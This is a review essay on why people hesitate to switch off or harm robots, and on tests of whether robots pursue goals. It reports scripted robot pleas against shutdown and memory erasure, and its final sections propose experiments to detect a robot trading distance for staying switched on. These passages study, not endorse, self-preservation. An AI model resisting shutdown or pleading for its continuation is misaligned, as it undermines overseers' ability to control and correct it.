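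Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, added the missing comparison with a silent robot. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about its coming birthday with some participants, and kept strictly to the task with the others. A voice from a loudspeaker then said they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao responded to 43 people with "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared, but stayed silent with the other 42.

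Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Whether Nao had been chatty made no significant difference to this choice, but it did affect how long the people who switched it off waited before they first tried the button.

| Average wait before trying to switch Nao off | Nao objected | Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty Nao | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
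| Task-only Nao | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

The researchers started timing after the plea ended, so these times don't include listening to it. People waited longest when a businesslike Nao suddenly said it was afraid. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst clashed with people's impression of the robot, and that they needed time to make sense of it. If people had waited because they believed that Nao had a will, they should have waited longer to switch off the chatty robot, since it had already told them about its likes and dislikes.

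The 14 people who left Nao on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two were curious whether Nao would go on interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. The six who mentioned its will come closest to saying that the robot wanted to stay on, but they were only 14% of those who heard the plea. One woman explained only that Nao had said he didn't want to be switched off.

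Nobody refused to switch off iCat, perhaps because participants were ordered to do it, whereas those in the Nao study were only offered the choice. People also obeyed orders to harm a robot in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments that Horstmann and colleagues describe. Every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human victim, although many seemed uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot.

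Neither of the switch-off studies asked everyone whether the robot had desires. Gena, Manini and colleagues (2023) asked this in *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?*, but of only 32 computing students, in two groups of 16. Nao helped each student with a crossword. In the first group, it began to flail after five minutes, said it had a virus, and begged the student not to tell the programmer, who would erase its memory. These students gave Nao 5.75 out of 10 for emotions, against 2.87 in the group that saw no breakdown. For desires and intentions, the first group gave it 6.8 and the second 5.3, which was not a significant difference, even though Nao had just told the first group that it didn't want to lose its memories.

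The study had so few people that it could easily have missed a real effect on desires. The result for emotions is also uncertain, because the paper gives standard deviations of about 12 on a ten-point scale, which is impossible. A student who answers that Nao can be scared may only be describing how it had just behaved.

### A hammer and a crawling toy

For *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007), Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues had 25 students destroy a small robot with a hammer. The robot, a cheap Crawling Microbug, used two light sensors to follow a flashlight. The researchers set both sensors to full sensitivity in the "smart" version. In the "stupid" version, they turned one sensor down so far that the robot wandered at random.

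Each student played with the robot for three minutes. A computer then announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter told the student to kill it immediately, before it could pass on its genes. If the student hesitated, the experimenter repeated the order. According to Horstmann and colleagues, every student obeyed.

On average, the students hit the stupid robot 9.6 times and the smart one 3.4 times (p = 0.045). Bartneck and colleagues had expected people to hold back from a robot that seemed more alive, but they admit that the number of blows is hard to interpret. For example, a single hard blow might be a mercy killing. The two versions ended up about equally damaged, and robots hit more often did not break into more pieces. Women rated the robot as more intelligent than men did, yet hit it somewhat more often, apparently because they had more trouble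 with the hammer. People might also go easier on a robot that looks more expensive. The researchers planned to measure how long each student hesitated before the first blow, but their camera recorded no sound, so they couldn't tell when the experimenter gave the order.

Several students objected. One said the robot was innocent, and another exclaimed "This is inhumane!", much like the colonel who stopped Tilden's minesweeper test. Nearly all the students giggled or laughed toward the end. The researchers compare this to the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants, though some students may have enjoyed smashing a toy.

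The robot counted as dead only when it had stopped moving and its lights were out. The researchers had glued in the batteries so that it would not fail too quickly. Some students may therefore have seen it keep crawling after they hit it. Nobody recorded whether this made them more reluctant to hit it again.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) studied the effect of giving a robot a backstory. In what appears to be this experiment, as summarised by Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, people hesitated more to strike a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had first read about its personal preferences and experiences. A story can thus make people reluctant to harm a robot without changing what the robot can do. The title of an online video could have the same effect.

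### How harm can add a mind

Deliberate harm can lead people to attribute more mind to the victim, even though people often assume that something must have a mind before anyone can wrong it. In four experiments in *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013), people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state if somebody had deliberately harmed them. In a fifth, harm led people to attribute less mind to conscious victims.

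*People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a scientist stabbing a robot called George with a scalpel. It reports that people thought the victims of harm were more capable of feeling pain, and also of emotions, hunger, self-control and planning.

The proposed explanation is that people think of a wrong as having both a wrongdoer and a victim. When they see only the wrongdoer, they infer a victim. A victim must be able to feel pain, and something that feels pain probably has other mental states too. The experiment with babies illustrates the wrongdoer's role, because the mechanical claw seemed to have goals once it had done harm.

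Wieringa and colleagues repeated the robot experiment online twice, with 429 and 677 people. In their story, Dr Richardson either oils the circuits of a robot named George or stabs a scalpel into its sensors. The researchers also varied whether George could detect and show emotions. People rated how far they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | First experiment: harmed | First experiment: unharmed | Second experiment: harmed | Second experiment: unharmed |
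|---|---|---|---|---|
| George shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| George shows no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the ratings in both experiments, but even the highest average was well below the scale's midpoint of 4. Most people denied that George could feel pain, and the stabbing made them only a little less firm. Harm accounted for 1 to 2% of the variation in the ratings, while the description of George's emotional abilities accounted for 8 to 14%.

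Unlike the original study, these experiments found no overall increase in the mind that people attributed to George. In a statistical model of the first experiment, harm raised the mind rating by 0.13 points by making George seem more capable of pain, but lowered it by 0.18 points in other ways, for a total of −0.05. In the second, the two effects were +0.20 and −0.21. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may play down a victim's mind to make the harm seem more acceptable, or that they react automatically at first and then remind themselves that George is a machine. The model can't prove either explanation. It can't even prove that the pain ratings influenced the mind ratings, because people gave both in the same questionnaire.

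In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) showed 253 people pictures of robotic or human figures and found that participants attributed more mind to figures that were visibly injured. This increase was associated with perceived pain and empathy. Helping a robot may also lead people to attribute more mind to it, according to *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*.

### The injury in films of recovery

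In Skild AI's film of the robot with cut legs, viewers learn of a deliberate injury before they see any recovery. If harming a robot does make people see more of a mind in it, they may think this one can suffer before it takes a step. They could then attribute to the recovery an impression that came partly from the injury. An accident should add less to that impression, because Wieringa and colleagues note that unintended harm does not have the same effect. In their results, though, even deliberate harm only slightly increases the robot's perceived capacity for pain, which isn't the same as a will to go on.

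Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, showed each of 160 people one of five real company videos. Four of the videos featured Boston Dynamics robots, either the doglike Spot or the humanoid Atlas. The robot either demonstrated a skill or tried to do something while a person interfered, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick.

Harm had no overall effect on how much of a mind viewers attributed to the robots (p = 0.65). They rated Spot as less conscious when someone mistreated it. People can apparently feel more pity for a robot without believing more strongly that it has a mind. Viewers who saw Atlas mistreated thought it deserved more compassion and protection than those who saw it unharmed did, but they did not rate it as significantly more conscious.

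The clips differed in other ways. The unharmed Spot opened a door, which may have impressed people more than a robot keeping its balance. Only about 32 people watched each clip, fewer than the researchers had planned for. None of the robots lost a part, so the result may not apply to amputation.

Two changes to the film of the robot with cut legs would help separate the effect of the injury from the effect of the recovery. Researchers could show only the walk on stumps, telling half the viewers that engineers had just cut the legs and the other half that the robot was built that way. The movements would be identical, so any difference in the answers would come from the supposed injury. Researchers could also stop the film straight after the cut. If viewers of that version already say that the robot wants to go on, its recovery can't be the reason.

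### Which cues the experiments vary

Films of robots recovering usually lack a spoken plea, a cue that strongly affected people in the laboratory. The table shows how the experiments handled this cue and three others.

| Experiment | Spoken plea | Visible injury | Apparent intelligence | Continued effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, iCat | Always present | None | Varied | Not tested |
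| Bartneck and colleagues, hammer | None | Caused by the participants | Varied | Possible after each blow, but not measured |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Varied | None | Not varied directly | Not tested |
| Gena and colleagues | Varied together with a breakdown | None | Not varied directly | Nao tried to resume the game, but only in the breakdown group |
| Wieringa and colleagues | None | Harm varied in a written story | Emotional ability varied | Not tested |
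| Küster and Swiderska | None | Varied in pictures | Not tested | Not tested |
| Küster and colleagues | None | Blows but no lasting damage | Differed between clips | Differed between clips |

Horstmann and colleagues isolated the effect of the plea most cleanly and found that it changed what people did. But a plea states the robot's supposed wish in words, whereas people who watch a robot limp on have to attribute a wish to it themselves. None of these experiments varied only whether the robot kept trying, which is the most important cue for persistent robots.

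### Other reasons to hesitate

Politeness could explain much of the hesitation to switch off iCat. Bartneck and colleagues cite evidence that people return favours to computers that have helped them. After eight minutes of good advice from a pleasant partner, people may feel rude cutting it off mid-sentence, whatever they think it is.

Participants also had practical worries. The robots belonged to somebody else, and Nao's button was so awkward that eleven people who tried to switch it off needed the experimenter's help. Someone afraid of damaging borrowed equipment will hesitate just as visibly as someone afraid of killing something. Sympathy doesn't show that people think a robot has a mind, either. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* notes that people feel bad for robots that seem to suffer, whether or not they explicitly believe that robots have mental states. On the depiction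 account, they could be feeling sorry for a character the robot depicts.

Researchers could test these explanations by having Nao object to something that doesn't threaten it, such as moving a chair. If just as many people gave in, they would be complying with a request rather than protecting a life. Researchers could also warn people that the robot will protest, which should remove most of the surprise, or tell them that it is going to be scrapped, which should reduce their fear of breaking it.

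Participants also lost nothing by leaving Nao on, so even a slight scruple was enough to make them refuse. Under the naïve utility calculus, their refusal is therefore very weak evidence of how much they thought was at stake. An experimenter could offer them five euros to press the button, then twenty, and record how many still refused.

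## Tests that separate pursuing a goal from looking as if one does

How long a person hesitates before switching off a robot depends on how that person perceives it. To find out whether the robot is pursuing a goal, researchers have to test the robot itself, not just watch it, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

### Two wires that look like fear or love

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary toy carts in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One of them has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the same side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If there is a lamp ahead on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the left wheel turns faster, and the cart swerves to the right. The cart seems to be afraid of the lamp because it turns away from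 it and slows down in the dark.

Braitenberg then crossed the wires, or let the light slow the motors instead, and got three more characters.

| Wiring | More light speeds the motor up | More light slows the motor down |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor to the motor on its own side | Turns away from the lamp and slows in the dark ("fear") | Turns toward the lamp and comes to rest facing it ("love") |
| Each sensor to the opposite motor | Turns toward the lamp and rams it ("aggression") | Lingers near the lamp, then turns away and heads for others ("exploration") |

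Nothing in these carts represents a lamp or a feeling about one. Braitenberg thought that people who see only the behaviour of such a machine usually imagine something more complicated inside, because inventing a mechanism is easier than working one out from the outside.

Something similar happened with a real robot in August 2026. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) describes a humanoid that won a 400-metre race in Beijing with its arms held high near its face. Viewers compared it to a shy person hiding behind their hands. Han Gang, who worked on the robot's motion control, said of the posture, "It feels that this is more comfortable," though Han also explained it mechanically. Swinging the arms fast heats the shoulder joints and uses energy the robot needs to finish the race, so training in simulation gradually led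 to a posture that put less load on the joints.

Another robot at the same games covered 100 metres about two tenths of a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. Taylor (2026), in *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now*, reports that it ran past the finish at full speed, hit a cushioned wall and fell, because nobody had programmed it to stop. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that several robots crashed into the padded barrier after a later race, including the winner, which had finished in 8.64 seconds. Staff sprayed some of the fallen machines with fire extinguishers.

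Up to the finishing line, a robot that is trying to reach the line behaves exactly like one that simply runs. They differ only afterwards, when the first has no further reason to run. Even the crash after the line is ambiguous, because human sprinters also run through the line and, at indoor meetings, often end up in the padding. Taylor's statement about the program is better evidence than the crash. Without access to the program, an investigator has to create a situation in which the two kinds of robot would act differently, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

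### Scoring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea base their measures on behaviour alone, and tried them on bacteria. A gut bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a moment, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. When the concentration of food is rising, it tumbles less often, so it swims further towards food than away from it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer divides a bacterium's path to food into 100 equal stretches and finds that 65 lead toward the food and 35 away from it. A particle drifting at random would average 50 of each, so the bacterium shows some persistence. Suppose also that it starts one millimetre from the food and swims three millimetres to get there, three times the direct distance. If it does about as well starting from any side of the food, it also shows some plasticity.

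The scores allow comparisons that words like "determined" do not. An engineer could calculate them for a robot before and after it loses a leg to see whether it has only slowed down or has also become worse at holding its course. But the observer must first say what the goal is. The sprinter scores almost perfectly if the goal is the finish line and the measurement stops there. If the measurement continues for two more seconds, the robot is moving steadily away from its supposed goal.

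Braitenberg's aggressive cart would also score well. It reaches the lamp from many starting points and turns back towards it if pushed off course. Lee and McShea would accept this, because they set out to measure how goal-directed a thing's behaviour is, whatever produces it. Someone who wants to know whether the cart goes to the lamp because of what it will find there needs a different test.

### Spoiling the outcome, or breaking its link to the action

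Animal psychologists have long faced this problem. A rat that runs to its food may want the food and expect to reach it by running, or the sight of the food may simply trigger running. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two conditions an action must meet before we explain it by a desire and a belief. The action should change when its outcome loses its value, and also when it no longer produces that outcome.

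Outcome devaluation tests the first condition. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, the experimenter feeds it pellets away from the lever, then gives it an injection that makes it ill, so it learns to dislike them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, so that the rat can't learn from new pellets that pressing has become unpleasant. It can only press less if it combines two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Adams and Dickinson found in 1981 that rats did press less. But Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing as before, which psychologists call a habit, although they too had learned to dislike the pellets.

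To test the second condition, the experimenter keeps the pellets just as attractive but delivers them equally often when the rat does nothing. Pressing then makes no difference, so a rat that presses in order to get food should slow down. A harsher version reverses the link. In Wayne Hershberger's 1986 experiment, a food bowl moved in the same direction as a chick but twice as far. The bowl drew away when the chick ran toward it and caught up when the chick walked away. The chicks kept running toward the food and did not learn to turn round. They failed the test, even though running to food looks like a clear case of trying to get something. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw on a later article by Heyes and Dickinson to reach the same conclusion, that approaching food does not in itself show an intention and that only strict laboratory tests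 can.

To apply the devaluation test to a walking robot, researchers would have to make forward movement worthless, give the robot no further training, and see whether it still walks. A policy with fixed weights would presumably keep walking, because the reward plays no part after training. An overtrained rat likewise keeps responding after devaluation.

That comparison also shows that behaviour can fail a devaluation test and still be goal-directed in Lee and McShea's sense. A woman who drives to her old office on the first day of a new job fails the test, but she steers round obstacles and corrects her course the whole way. The test separates behaviour that depends on the present value of its outcome from behaviour that depended on it only in the past.

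### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a closely related idea into a formal definition for machines, in which an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts a firm with a rock. The firm sets a price to maximise its profit, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

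Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The ice under it is slippery, so it goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and slides the other way with a probability of 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenters can now change one thing at a time and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials.

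| Change | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | What an agent that wants cheese does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Chooses right |
| The cheese is usually on the left (0.9) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Switches to left |
| The ice usually sends it the wrong way (0.75) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Switches to left, in order to slide right |

The last row repeats Hershberger's problem, because a mouse that keeps choosing right on the slippery ice is like the chicks that kept running after the bowl.

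The method can also distinguish a goal from a means. The mouse cares which square it reaches, but perhaps only because of the cheese. Experimenters can remove the connection between position and cheese, for example by making cheese equally likely on every square, and then change the ice again. If the mouse now ignores the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese. If it still adjusts its choices to end up on the right, being there is a goal in itself.

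Kenton and colleagues apply their definition of an agent strictly. A thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room got cold. Most trained policies aren't agents either, since after training they don't adapt to a change in what their actions do. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently for a cooler, and the training process would have produced a different policy if actions had different effects. So the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent, and so does the training process that produced the policy. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

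Braitenberg's carts fail too. If somebody swaps the aggressive cart's motor cables, it becomes fearful, turns away from every lamp, and never corrects itself.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on this definition, and makes explicit that such a system needs a model of how its actions lead to outcomes. A robot could meet this requirement with an explicit simulation of its body, or with what a neural network has learned about the effects of its commands.

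### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

The approaches of Heyes and Dickinson and of Kenton and colleagues require experiments. Other researchers, building on Dennett's intentional stance, have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is from its observed behaviour alone.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same path. An agent explanation names a goal and supposes that the system usually takes a best step toward it. A device explanation is a list of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

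P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Each term on the right is an average over all the goals or all the lists of reactions considered. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. Orseau and colleagues allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The device could react to what was in front of it and to its own last move, so there are about 100 trillion possible lists of reactions. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

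| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

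For the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, which makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely (e^6.85). The third row matters for damaged robots because a clumsy path can still be evidence of a goal if the goal is hard enough to reach. The fourth row is similar to the case of Gaak, the robot that left its exhibition. A short rule about turning predicts the triangle's path far better than any of the four goals does, though Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls".

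A system's complexity can count as evidence that it has a goal. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board in front of it, but describing its reactions would take a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is brief. On this approach the network looks like an agent, although its weights are fixed. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that such a network is an agent, and they object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. By that standard, the rock in the pipe might pass for an agent by accident.

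MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a choice between two labels. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, the score is

MEG = max over β of [average of ln P_β(choice)] − ln(1/n), where P_β(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility).

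MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. β has the same role as in inverse planning, and a value of zero means that the system chooses at random. The formula uses whichever β best predicts the system's choices, so a system doesn't have to be competent to get a positive score.

Suppose a mouse can go toward some cheese or away from it, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "toward" a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chose by tossing a coin would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because it is just as predictable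 as one that always went toward it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

They also calculated the score for a simulated walker on a grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew it toward the edge. When they enlarged the target area, so that more ways of walking would succeed, an optimal walker's score for reaching it went down, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. By the same reasoning, a robot that still crosses the room on three legs may give more evidence of a goal than one that does so on four, since far fewer sequences of joint movements would get it there. The measure thus partly supports spectators who are more impressed by the limping robot, but only as evidence that its goal is to cross the room.

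The score's inventors acknowledge its limits. Calculating it requires running other policies in the same environment, so film of a robot isn't enough. The score can change a great deal when circumstances change, and it depends on which variables the investigator considers. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so investigators have to look at effects on the world. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and a low score may only mean that the investigator chose the wrong ones.

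### Is the answer in the robot or in the observer?

Some researchers doubt that these tests measure anything in the system itself, because the results depend on the investigator's choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without adopting a frame of reference, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Choosing a frame involves deciding, for instance, where the system ends and its environment begins, and what counts as the source of an action.

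Whether the modular robots select their own movements depends on where one draws the system's boundary, because their policy ran on a separate computer. The metal body alone only carries out radio messages, but a system that includes the computer selects its own movements. After an amputation, the same policy moves both the limping body and the severed leg, so one could count them as one system or two.

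*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects to making agency a property of a perspective, because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of anything. It instead sorts systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and proposes that only systems in the highest class could be agents.

The objection may assume too much. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both statements are objective once somebody has named the frame. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own method's results depend similarly on the choice of model. They show that if the investigator leaves a system's real objective out of the model, the method will label whatever leads to that objective as the objective. For example, if a model of a walking robot includes whether the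 robot is upright but not how far it has gone, the method would label staying upright as the robot's goal, and a reader might mistake this for a drive to survive.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition. The limping robot could likewise be heading for the wall, going forward, or matching a commanded speed. An experiment can distinguish any two of these descriptions by making them conflict, for example by moving the mark to the other wall. Experiments can't test every possible description, but other sciences can't test every possible hypothesis either.

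MacDermott and colleagues' thought experiments are less persuasive. In one, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random. They proved that their measure gives zero when a system cannot affect the supposed goal. That seems the right answer about the evidence, even if the mouse is very hungry.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise attempts to find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a second program to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is a warning that two systems can do the same thing with quite different insides. But the networks learned to sort points into classes rather than to reach a destination, so the result is weak evidence about whether researchers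 could find a destination in a robot's controller.

A more practical complaint is that a system may fail to reach a goal because it can't, rather than because it isn't trying. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that addresses this. It measures a system's abilities in controlled tasks, calculates the best the system could do with those abilities, and compares this with what the system does. It would be fairer to judge a robot with a missing leg this way than against its performance before the accident.

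### The four robots

No published experiment has tested the four damage-recovering robots with devaluation or either of the formal measures. The table entries marked "observed" come from the engineers' own experiments, and the rest are predictions based on how the robots work.

| Robot | Persistence | The outcome loses its value | Actions have new effects | A goal predicts behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
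| 2006, models its own body | Walks again with a shortened leg (observed) | Should pass once it plans again, because it can compute a gait for any score | Passes for a shortened leg (observed); should fail if someone swaps two motor cables | Yes: whatever the score rewards |
| 2015, searches a map of gaits | Walks again after five kinds of damage (observed) | Should pass only in part, because its stored predictions are about speed | Passes for damage by testing gaits (observed) | Yes: distance in a given direction |
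| 2025, LocoFormer | Walks again on three legs or on stumps (observed) | Should fail, because the policy does not consult its reward | Changes its gait (observed), but its weights stay the same | Yes: the commanded speed and direction |
| 2026, robot made of modules | Usually keeps moving better than its original controller (observed in simulation) | Should fail, for the same reason | Changes its movements (observed in simulation), but its weights stay the same | Yes, though "do what the experts did" may predict as well |

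The 2006 robot should do best on devaluation, because its program could use the same self-model to plan for a new score without any practice on the floor. It would have to plan again first, since a robot already performing a finished gait plays it through to the end. The comparison with the rat is also a little generous to the robot, because the rat's own illness changes how it values the pellets, while a person has to write the new score into the robot's program.

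The 2015 robot is an intermediate case. It uses the measured distance to guide its search, so if the score changed, it would gradually move to other gaits. But it starts with predictions of how fast each gait is, and these would mislead it until it had corrected them through trials, which a strict devaluation test doesn't allow.

LocoFormer is the hardest to classify. It began to walk when commands to its locked wheels stopped having their usual effect. Liu and colleagues also ran it on two legs with no ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt, kept the memory of the fall, and walked stably on the third. This looks much like the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require. But the network computes its commands from its whole history by a rule that never changes, so the robot passes their test only if "policy" means how it responds to what it senses now, rather than the rule itself. Kenton's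 mouse also learns from earlier trials, which is a good reason to prefer that reading.

LocoFormer adapts only how it walks. If engineers changed the scoring to penalize walking, the trained network would keep issuing the same commands. An operator can stop the robot by commanding a speed of zero, but that command is a signal and doesn't change the value of walking. Similarly, a rat can learn to press a lever only when a lamp is on, yet still press out of habit for food it no longer likes.

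The oldest and clumsiest of the four robots probably comes closest to having a goal in the psychologists' sense, while the one whose recovery looks most lifelike probably fails the test. How impressive a recovery looks is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot acts for the sake of an outcome.

### A test of moving against surviving

None of these tests has yet separated a goal of moving from a goal of surviving. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary circumstances, because a robot has to keep working to keep moving. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect a final goal only through some intermediate condition, the system will appear at least as goal-directed toward the condition as toward the goal. A robot whose movements affect the distance it covers only through the state of its body may therefore appear to care about its body for its own sake.

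Kenton and colleagues tell a means from a goal by cutting the link between them, and the same method can be used here. Suppose a robot can choose between two tracks and can detect what is at the end of each. Some tracks end at a red gate that switches the robot off for good. The others end in a pen where it stays on but can't move. The robot can't travel any further in either case, so staying on is no longer a means of doing so.

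| Choice | If its goal is to move | If its goal is to survive | If it can't tell the endings apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m to the gate, or 20 m to the pen | 100 m | 20 m | Same choice as in the next row |
| 20 m to the gate, or 100 m to the pen | 100 m | 100 m | Same choice as in the row above |
| 50 m to the gate, or 50 m to the pen | No preference | The pen | No preference |

A robot that moves for the sake of moving would also choose the same in the first two rows, so the experimenters must distinguish it from a robot that hasn't understood the gate. They can put the gate halfway along a track, with the pen at the far end and an open detour round the gate. Both goals then give the robot a reason to take the detour, since it would lose half its distance at the gate. A robot that avoids the gate halfway but walks into it at the end of a longer track has understood the gate and prefers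 to cover more distance.

Some robots might value both. The experimenters could then lengthen the track to the gate until the robot makes the other choice. If it gives up 30 extra metres to stay on but not 40, it values staying on at between 30 and 40 metres.

The robot's avoidance could still be a habit. A policy with fixed weights that learned to avoid red gates in training, where they always reduced the distance it travelled, might also avoid them at the end of a track, just as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever. To test this, the experimenters should make the red gate harmless and have a blue one switch the robot off, then show the robot a few times what each gate now does to a second robot. If it is avoiding the loss of power rather than the colour red, it should start to avoid the blue gate, including at the end of a track.

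As built, none of the four robots could take this test, because none can recognise a gate or look that far ahead. If engineers added the two tracks to the 2006 robot's simulation and left its scoring unchanged, it would choose the 100 metres and be switched off. The sprinter in Beijing accidentally went through a rough version of the test, since it hit the wall after the race was over. But it may not have been able to detect the wall or stop in time, so the crash is weak evidence of what it would have preferred.

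Passing would show that a robot gives up distance to stay on, and that it does so flexibly, but not where this preference came from. Training with a large enough bonus for every second of operation might produce it, so an engineer could perhaps make a failing robot pass by changing a single number in the reward. Passing also would not show that the robot fears the gate or feels anything about it, or that the goal is its own. It would not even show that the robot minds ceasing to exist, since it might only be avoiding being off. To separate those two, the experimenters could have it choose between a track where it spends a night without power and one where it keeps its power but loses everything it has learned.

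## What more a will or an agent might need

Even if a robot traveled less far in order to stay switched on, philosophers would disagree about whether the preference for staying on was its own. Some think there is nothing more to find out once we know how the robot behaves. Others ask where its goal came from, whether the robot would fall apart if it stopped acting, or whether it has ever been inclined to stop.

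### When prediction is enough

Dennett requires the least. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and better than the alternatives do, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. He still holds that beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour that exist whether or not anyone notices them. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would know how the broker's fingers were going to move, but they would miss that quite different movements could have placed the same order.

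The comparison with other methods rules out many objects. Someone could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be there, but nobody needs that supposition to predict it. The limping robot is a better candidate. A viewer who supposes that it is trying to reach the wall can predict that it will turn back toward the wall after a shove, without knowing anything about its motors. An engineer who knows that the robot follows a commanded direction can predict this just as well, and so gains little by saying that the robot wants to reach the wall.

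Dennett's view does not support the claim that the robot wants to live, because that claim could well lead to wrong predictions, such as that the robot will spare its remaining legs or stop at a drop.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold a modest version of this position in their 2011 book on group agency. Their example is a small robot that moves around a table top and sets fallen cylinders upright. *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2016) lists their three conditions for agency: states that represent how things are, states that motivate the agent, and the ability to act on both. The robot detects that a cylinder is lying down, its program favours upright cylinders, and it sets the cylinder upright. A robot that limps toward a mark it can detect would qualify in the same way. One that walks forward on command, without representing a destination, is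 a weaker case.

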